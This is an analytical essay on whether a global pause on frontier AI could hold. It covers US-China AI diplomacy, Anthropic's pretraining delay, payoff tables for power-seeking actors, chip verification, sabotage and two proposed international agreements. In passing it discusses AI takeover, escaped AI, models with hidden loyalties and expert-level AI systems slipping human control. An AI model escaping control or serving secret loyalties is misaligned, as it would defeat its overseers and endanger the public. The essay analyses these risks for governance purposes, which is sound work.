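President Trump has repeatedly said that he does not want to slow down. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that called for care. He added that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports.

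The economy gives the president a reason to avoid slowing AI even if he takes the danger seriously. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to hopes about AI. If slowing AI caused a crash, he would be blamed immediately, but he might get no credit for preventing a takeover that never happened. He also wants the United States to stay ahead. His conduct is consistent with thinking the risk is small, fearing China, or valuing dominance for its own sake.

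On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but they don't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

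In September Trump and Xi decided to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says the Shenzhen meeting would advance their new dialogue. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

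Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, their meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, farming and Iran. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. The only concrete guardrail came from Bessent, who said afterwards that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported on the day of the meeting that the details of the incident channel had not yet been settled. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate AI talks due in November. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

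Like shared alignment research, an incident channel and a rule about weapons are easier to agree on than a pause. Both countries are safer if each warns the other about an escaped AI, and neither loses its place in the race. The US government showed where it thought the race mattered by tightening restrictions on selling advanced chips to China just before the summit.

China's state news agency, Xinhua, quoted Xi as telling Trump that their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In July Xi had said that AI should not be developed by one country alone, and he has since proposed that Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and their partners build a shared community for open-source AI.

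None of this commits a Chinese company to develop AI more slowly. Open-source AI could also make a pause harder to enforce, because once a company has published a model, anyone with enough chips can copy it and develop it further. Xi's position fits a government that fears losing control of AI. It also fits a government that is behind, because sharing models helps it catch up and an American slowdown would help it even more. The hostile reaction in China Daily to Amodei's plan suggests that Beijing would not accept pacing combined with chip controls, though one newspaper's commentary is not a government refusal.

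### Caution, commerce or control of the rules

Anthropic publicly did more to slow down than its rivals, so most of the argument about motives concerns Anthropic. Its admirers think its caution is sincere, while sceptics think it uses safety as marketing or wants rules its competitors can't afford to follow.

If the caution is sincere, Anthropic should make some sacrifices when nobody is watching, let outsiders check its work and extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January. It should not necessarily stop alone. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), explains why with rough numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, but only a 60% chance if another company in the race does. If Anthropic stopped and another company took its place, the risk of a bad outcome would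 double from 20% to 40%. So Anthropic could keep going while sincerely asking everyone to slow down. The weakness of this reasoning is that every company can use it, including OpenAI if Altman believes his company is the careful one.

RogerDearnaley also suggests that the companies can now be more cautious with less risk of losing their lead. American firms have made it harder for Chinese ones to train on their models' answers, and Chinese firms have started to fall behind as a result. If he is right, Anthropic may have slowed down because that risk fell, without having become more worried about a takeover. It could then speed up again if Chinese companies caught up.

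If Anthropic mainly wants commercial advantage, we would expect it to slow down where customers won't notice, keep its products on schedule and make the most of the publicity. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's products arrived on time. Two came out ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November, while the delay affected a training run that outsiders could not see. Nor had they seen the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wonders whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on the next stage of training anyway.

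The timing of the share sale supports this explanation less than it first seems to. Anthropic had already raised $81 billion, in the largest initial share sale on record, when Amodei published his second essay. Before the sale, the company listed the delay in its prospectus as a risk to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Such a warning would be an unusual form of advertising, although companies are legally required to disclose risks. Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

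Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, WPXI reports. The rise is only weak evidence that investors thought the delay would not hurt the company much. The prospectus had already disclosed the delay, and the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

Amodei accepts that caution can benefit a company, and his idea of a "race to the top" depends on it. When people who chose to work at Anthropic tell the companies they turned down that a particular safety practice was the reason, those companies become more interested in the practice. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that this trade-off is worthwhile. He thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, and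 that it could set an example from second place.

If Anthropic wants to bend regulation to its own benefit, as some suspect, it should favour rules that burden small competitors more than itself, and seek protection from lawsuits and stricter state laws. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that Amodei's proposals would let established companies write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who would be able to switch it off. That is a fair worry about human power grabs, whatever Amodei's motives are.

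But Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. His waiting period would also most affect the leading company, which in November was Anthropic, because it applies to models that advance the frontier. His support for chip controls fits the capture theory better, since the controls hold back Chinese competitors without burdening Anthropic.

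These motives can coexist, and people inside one company may have different ones. The events of 2026 don't show whether anyone in charge is power-seeking in the sense used here. No company has yet faced a rival that had verifiably stopped, so none has had to show whether it would race against one. A would-be ruler would also use six weeks to protect a model's weights and improve its alignment. Using outside evaluators is a better sign, because they might discover a hidden loyalty if the company lets them look for one.

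We also don't know how much takeover risk these leaders think they are taking. The commenter RogerDearnaley says Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% to 25%. Another commenter, Afterimage, guesses that Amodei would put it below 1% if Anthropic reached superintelligence first with him in charge. With a threshold of 10%, a leader who applied the first estimate to his own company would stop if his rivals did, while one who believed the second would carry on even if they stopped.

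Anthropic's decision in January may be more informative. If its security and alignment work is finished by then, pretraining will begin whether or not the company is sincere. If the work is late and Google or OpenAI has pulled ahead, a company that cared mainly about its position would be tempted to declare the work finished rather than fall further behind. The outside evaluators may be able to show whether it really is finished, if they are free to publish what they find.

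## How a pause could hold with power-seeking actors present, and how likely it is

Outside evaluators may be able to show whether one company keeps its word, but a pause that lasted for years would also have to restrain actors who want to race. Some are only tempted. They prefer a joint pause to a joint race but would cheat if they could. Others are in deadlock, which means they prefer a race even to a pause that everyone keeps, so a measure that keeps tempted actors from cheating may not work on them.

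### Making a would-be ruler want a pause

Take the would-be ruler from the earlier example who holds a tenth of the world's control, gets less and less out of additional power (a = 0.5), and owes half the value of absolute rule simply to being alive in a world that humans run. At a takeover risk of 10%, a joint race is worth slightly more to him than a joint pause, so he is in deadlock. The table shows what various measures would do to his payoffs:

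| Measure | Joint pause | Racing alone | Joint race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.68 | Deadlock |
| Inspectors expose any cheating at once | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 | Deadlock |
| The deal raises his share of control to 15% | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.68 | Tempted |
| Rivals have a 30% chance of wrecking any race | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.64 | Tempted |
| Law leaves him only 40% of control if he wins | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.59 | Tempted |
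| The same law, with inspectors | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | Keeps the pause |

In the second row, his rivals start racing again once his cheating is exposed, so he gains no more than he would from a joint race. In the fourth, sabotage ends the race before anyone wins or any AI takes over, so he gets the same payoff as during the pause, minus 0.1 for the damage.

Inspections alone don't persuade him to pause, because he would rather race openly. Each of the next three measures makes him prefer a joint pause but leaves him tempted to cheat, and adding inspections to any of them would make him keep the deal. He is easier to persuade than someone who values each additional share of power as much as the last (a = 1). That person would prefer a joint pause only if the deal gave him at least 35% of the world's control, or if his rivals had at least a 56% chance of wrecking a race.

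### What inspectors can and cannot check

Verification deters actors who are tempted to cheat, because it reduces what they could gain, and it gives cautious actors more confidence that their rivals will pause too. It works best on things that are large, expensive and hard to hide. Building frontier AI takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that governments could therefore locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor what data centres do with them. Electricity use, sales records, surprise inspections and whistleblowers would help governments find hidden sites.

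Research is much harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations to train today could be matched with only 10<sup>22</sup> a little over four years from now. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually people's own computers. To avoid this, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient methods. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so inspectors could interview them. But an interview can't reliably reveal what somebody has worked out in private.

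Inspections can also expose secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues examine several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their institute, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says the ideal scheme would prove that one side is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack argues that new tools could make this possible.

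Those tools are not ready. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concludes that states cannot confidently check each other's large-scale AI work until researchers make significant progress on several problems. A pause agreed tomorrow would have to rely more on inspectors visiting data centres, and Scher and colleagues' draft would begin by giving them continuous physical access to the chips.

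Inspectors don't have to catch every violator. Under the law in the table, the would-be ruler complies with the pause if he thinks they have at least a 54% chance of exposing him before he wins. But even perfect monitoring will not stop him if he expects his rivals to explain away the evidence or avoid a confrontation.

### Sharing the gains

Benefit sharing can raise the payoff from a pause or lower the payoff from winning a race. An actor that wants money may settle for a guaranteed income, and Gan's model suggests that removing the commercial prize can slow companies considerably. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a scenario, Plan A, in which the gains are very large even though governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In that scenario, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the economy grows by about 100% a year by 2035, and the US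 government pays each citizen a dividend of roughly $1 million a year.

Growth on that scale would make it easier to pay everyone for waiting, but many economists would consider it implausible. Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* calls the speed at which AI transforms the economy perhaps the strongest target for critics, though Mowshowitz thinks slower growth would hardly change the recommendations. Slower growth would, however, leave less money to win over reluctant governments and companies.

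Power is harder to share than money because the shares can't add up to more than 100%. Raising the would-be ruler's share from 10% to 15% ends his deadlock, but the extra share comes from somebody else, who may then be less willing to pause. Without inspections, the deal would have to give him 64% of the world's control to remove his temptation to cheat, and no deal could give two rivals that much.

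A promise to share later also means little if the winner becomes strong enough to break it. Plan A addresses this by letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and by spreading computing power and robot factories to other countries. If this worked, no company or country could take everything back. A rival's success would then threaten cautious actors less, and power-seeking actors would gain less by winning. But the leaders would have to give up their lead before they could be sure the others would keep the deal, and a power-seeking leader would be the least willing to do so.

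### Sabotage and control of chips

A threat of sabotage lowers an actor's payoff from racing whether or not others race, so it can deter actors in deadlock. A government that feared domination could hack into a rival's AI project, or damage or bomb its data centres. Such threats resemble mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other in return.

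An important weakness of the analogy is that a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, while sabotage must succeed before the rival's AI is powerful enough to prevent it. A state would have to find the project, judge correctly how close it was to a dangerous capability, and destroy enough of it to set it back. The rival could make this harder by spreading the work over many sites or putting it underground. Since frontier AI improves in small steps, there is also no obvious line between an ordinary new model and a bid for dominance.

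A weak threat of sabotage may still end a deadlock. In the example, the would-be ruler stops preferring a joint race once the chance that it ends in sabotage reaches about 15%. Without inspectors, his rivals would need a 71% chance of successful sabotage to stop him from racing alone, which is a lot to expect of spies and saboteurs working against a major power.

Sabotage could also start a war. A state that attacks a nuclear power's data centres can't be sure that the other side will retaliate only against data centres. The AI Futures Project sees a race to superintelligence as a cause of war, ITmedia reports. Plan A still relies on the threat of attacks on computing power, but countries agree in advance to make theirs vulnerable to one another, so that breaking the deal puts it at risk. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It could be safer than improvised sabotage,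 because both sides would know where the chips were and which acts would bring an attack.

Controlling the supply of chips lowers an actor's chance of winning without destroying anything. It works whatever the actor's motive, but only if the actor can't make or smuggle in enough chips. If one side controls the chips, its rival may see the controls as an attempt to win the race, as China Daily did when Amodei proposed them. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to control the supply together and to direct export controls mainly at countries outside their agreement. The controls would then protect a pause both powers had accepted, instead of giving one of them an advantage.

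### Limits on what a winner could do

Laws, boards and employees can reduce a leader's personal gain from victory. In the table, a law that made the would-be ruler share power with a parliament and courts ended his deadlock without anyone paying or threatening him. If other countries could see that the law would hold, they would also have less reason to fear his victory and could pause more easily.

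Much depends on whether the limits would still hold after the victory. A president who could replace disobedient officials and soldiers with AI could largely ignore a court's ruling. So the limits have to take effect before anyone has such AI, for example through outside checks for secret loyalties in AI models and rules that keep any one person from controlling the strongest models.

People in the industry don't seem to expect much restraint from companies left to themselves. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports Daniel Kokotajlo's account of a show of hands among about 100 people, roughly 40% of whom worked for frontier AI companies. Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, asked how far ahead the first company to automate its own AI research would be, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. Typical answers were about three months and a third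 of the lead, or about one month. The respondents were not a random sample and could see one another's hands, so the figures are rough. But one month is close to what companies did in 2026, when they held back training for weeks at a time.

A law that applies to every company would help most with leaders who would slow down if their investors let them. It also moves the decision from the company to the government, which helps only if the government is more cautious than the company.

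### Pausing without the holdouts

A leader in AI could pause alone for less time than its lead, or a coalition could pause without waiting for every country to join. Neither approach directly changes what a holdout would gain by racing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the US and China both paused without global enforcement, they estimate that the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

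A short pause can still be useful as a signal. Partly for this reason, Lifland wants the United States to stop, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail. A government that seeks dominance would be less likely to stop first, so stopping would give China some evidence that the United States does not seek it. Followers might also progress more slowly during the pause, because they would have no newer American models to learn from. The largest benefit may be that the world could find out how a pause works at a time when failure would mean losing only a few months.

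A power-seeking holdout might use those months to overtake the leader, and even a cautious one might see a chance to take the lead. The approach is therefore safest when the lead is large and the pause is short, and it can't provide the many years that some researchers think alignment needs.

### Two designs for a global deal

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. It would ban training new models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so a new model trained with that many would be banned. People could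 keep using existing models and could build specialised AI, such as software for self-driving cars.

Under the draft, nobody could keep more computing power in one place outside monitored sites than 16 H100s provide. These Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 for 16 in 2025. If each did 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 16 would need about two years to reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A secret project would therefore have to run many such groups together or find a much more efficient method, which is why the draft also restricts research.

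Plan A would allow more progress. In the scenario, as ITmedia summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop developing new models but keep using existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI. AI is then allowed to improve gradually up to the level of top human experts, and by 2035 it does about 85% of all work. That limit stays in place until 2040 to give alignment research time to mature. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, told Axios that the same development would otherwise take about a year.

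| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on new AI | No training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Nothing better than top human experts before 2040 |
| AI research | Bans work that leads towards superintelligence or weakens inspections | Makes all of it public |
| Who runs it | A council that begins with the United States and China | A consortium of most countries |
| If someone cheats | Sanctions first, then disruption of the project | The cheat's chips are at risk of destruction |
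| When it ends | After alignment research has succeeded for years | In 2040, once AI has proved safe |

Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make leaders agree to a pause, and their design relies on pressure and force against those who refuse. That works if the most powerful governments are cautious. Plan A does more to reduce what anyone could win, because public research makes it hard to build a secret lead. *Total Research Transparency Would Be Nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this openness the plan's main mechanism. But if the deal collapsed, many companies would be close to the frontier, and in most of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a race is more dangerous when more teams take part.

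Whether to halt AI development or continue it slowly depends partly on how long a deal can last. The AI Futures Project chose gradual progress because it expects a complete shutdown to be unstable. In a reply on Mowshowitz's post, a member of its team gave the Plan A deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or becoming significantly degraded by 2040. If the risk of failure were the same every year from 2029, it would be about 6% a year. At that rate, a deal would have a 73% chance of lasting five years and a 28% chance of lasting twenty. A halt meant to last for decades would need a much lower yearly risk of failure.

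It also depends on how dangerous expert-level AI would be. One commenter on the post objects that millions of brilliant AI systems would escape human control long before 2040, however strictly people regulated them. The team member replies that a covert project would struggle to use those systems for AI research without being noticed, and would have about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. The team member gives such a project a roughly 10% chance of secretly building AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything by 2040. This reply addresses the risk from secret human projects better than the risk from the permitted AI itself. If the commenter is right about the permitted AI, MIRI's lower limit is safer.

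### Whether slowing down at home is enough

Amodei rejects both designs insofar as they involve a pause, and his dispute with the AI Futures Project is largely about how much time alignment needs. In his November essay he writes that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. Lifland infers from this that Amodei thinks a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, though he acknowledges that Amodei doesn't say so outright. Amodei's September essay did make coordination with China the third step of his plan, but only to the extent possible and with chip controls still in place.

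Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI to help them. His group's model also suggests that the measures Amodei has proposed or adopted would buy little time:

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
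|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these numbers are medians with wide uncertainty, and they come from one side of the dispute. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates more simply that if six more generations of Claude lead to the critical level of capability, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He thinks the companies should stop altogether.

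A domestic slowdown looks too short by Amodei's own standard. In September he hoped for an extra year or two, but according to Freedom Bunker, he estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Even a slowdown that used up the whole lead would therefore rarely provide more than a year. Amodei wants to extend the lead by keeping chips from China and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. If this raised the lead to 18 months, the United States could slow down by a year and still be ahead. But the controls would have to work before the most dangerous models arrived, which Amodei fears could be soon. They would also make China less willing to join the international agreement that he wants in the end.

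So Lifland's argument about time is more convincing, but Amodei has a point about feasibility, because the United States can pass a law about its own companies without China's agreement. A waiting period would also give governments practice in limiting AI development and checking that companies obey, which would be useful in a later agreement. Lifland calls the waiting period a good first step but wants it to be longer.

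### Who would control the enforcer

Any institution that can stop everyone else from building superintelligence is worth taking control of. Le Pogam raises this objection to Amodei's plan, calling the regulator the plan's single point of failure. A would-be ruler might support a pause if he expected to run the inspections, use them against his rivals and exempt his own project.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, and they would limit the enforcers through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. They argue that the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. This is a good answer to the claim that a pause creates more danger of tyranny than a race does, because the winner of a race might have an army of superintelligent machines,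 while an inspector who abuses his position has files and sanctions.

That answer is weaker for the end of the pause, when someone will have to build the first superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored project might be a condition for lifting the restrictions. Whoever ran that project would have no competitors and much of the power that the winner of a race would have had. It would be safer to let rival governments inspect the project independently, and to give none of them the right to train AI that the others could not examine. Two rulers could still conspire against everyone else, so excluding smaller countries from the inspections would be dangerous.

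Delay can also entrench whoever leads when it starts. Under the MIRI draft, the United States would lose its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, but the two strongest states would be in charge of the agreement. A dictator could use existing AI for surveillance throughout a pause, but during a race he could do so with better AI every year. Delay helps him mainly if it postpones a change that would have removed him.

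Negotiators also care about which country leads. Yishan, a commentator whom Mowshowitz discusses, thinks China might accept equality with the United States in AI but not permanent inferiority, while others expect Washington to insist on staying ahead. If both views are right, no deal is acceptable to both countries. Mowshowitz thinks the gains from an agreement could become large enough to change this, as has happened with peace treaties that once seemed impossible. Letting others catch up, as in Plan A, would make a deal fairer but would require the largest concession from the country now in the lead.

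### The odds of agreement

Suppose a pause needs five actors, and each has an 80% chance of being willing to join. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five agree is 33% (0.8<sup>5</sup>). If each has a 90% chance, it rises to 59%. An agreement can therefore be more likely to fail than to succeed even when each actor would probably join.

The actors' decisions are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an incident so alarming that each actor becomes 98% likely to join, and that without one each is 62% likely. Each actor's overall chance is still 80%, but the chance that all five join rises from 33% to about 50% (90% after an incident and 9% without one), because they tend to become willing at the same time. Mowshowitz gives the example of Covid-19, when governments did things within weeks that had seemed politically impossible. An incident helps less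 if the actors disagree about what it means, as many did after the attack on Hugging Face.

An unwilling actor can sometimes be compelled to pause. If the five are the US and Chinese governments and three American companies, a US law could bind the companies. Only the two governments would then have to agree, and if each has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that both do is 64%. If the law stopped an unwilling company only three times out of four, the chance of a pause would be 55%. A power-seeking company is therefore a much smaller obstacle than a power-seeking US or Chinese government, because no one can simply compel either country.

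Neither government seems anywhere near 80% likely to join a pause today. Trump opposes anything that would stifle AI, and Xi has offered cooperation without offering to slow down. If, for illustration, Washington had a 20% chance of becoming willing in the next few years, and Beijing would then be 60% likely to agree, the chance of a deal would be 12%. Beijing's 60% would depend partly on what Washington does, so a convincing first step by Washington could raise it.

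Few people have published forecasts of a pause. The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation it considers "plausible enough to aim for", but gives no probability that governments will adopt it. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of that probability, but its announcement doesn't include the estimate or the direction of the change. Scher and colleagues say only that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet.

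The 50% figure for Plan A applies only if governments have already made the deal. Multiplying the illustrative 12% chance of a deal by a 50% chance that it survives gives a 6% chance that a pause both begins and lasts.
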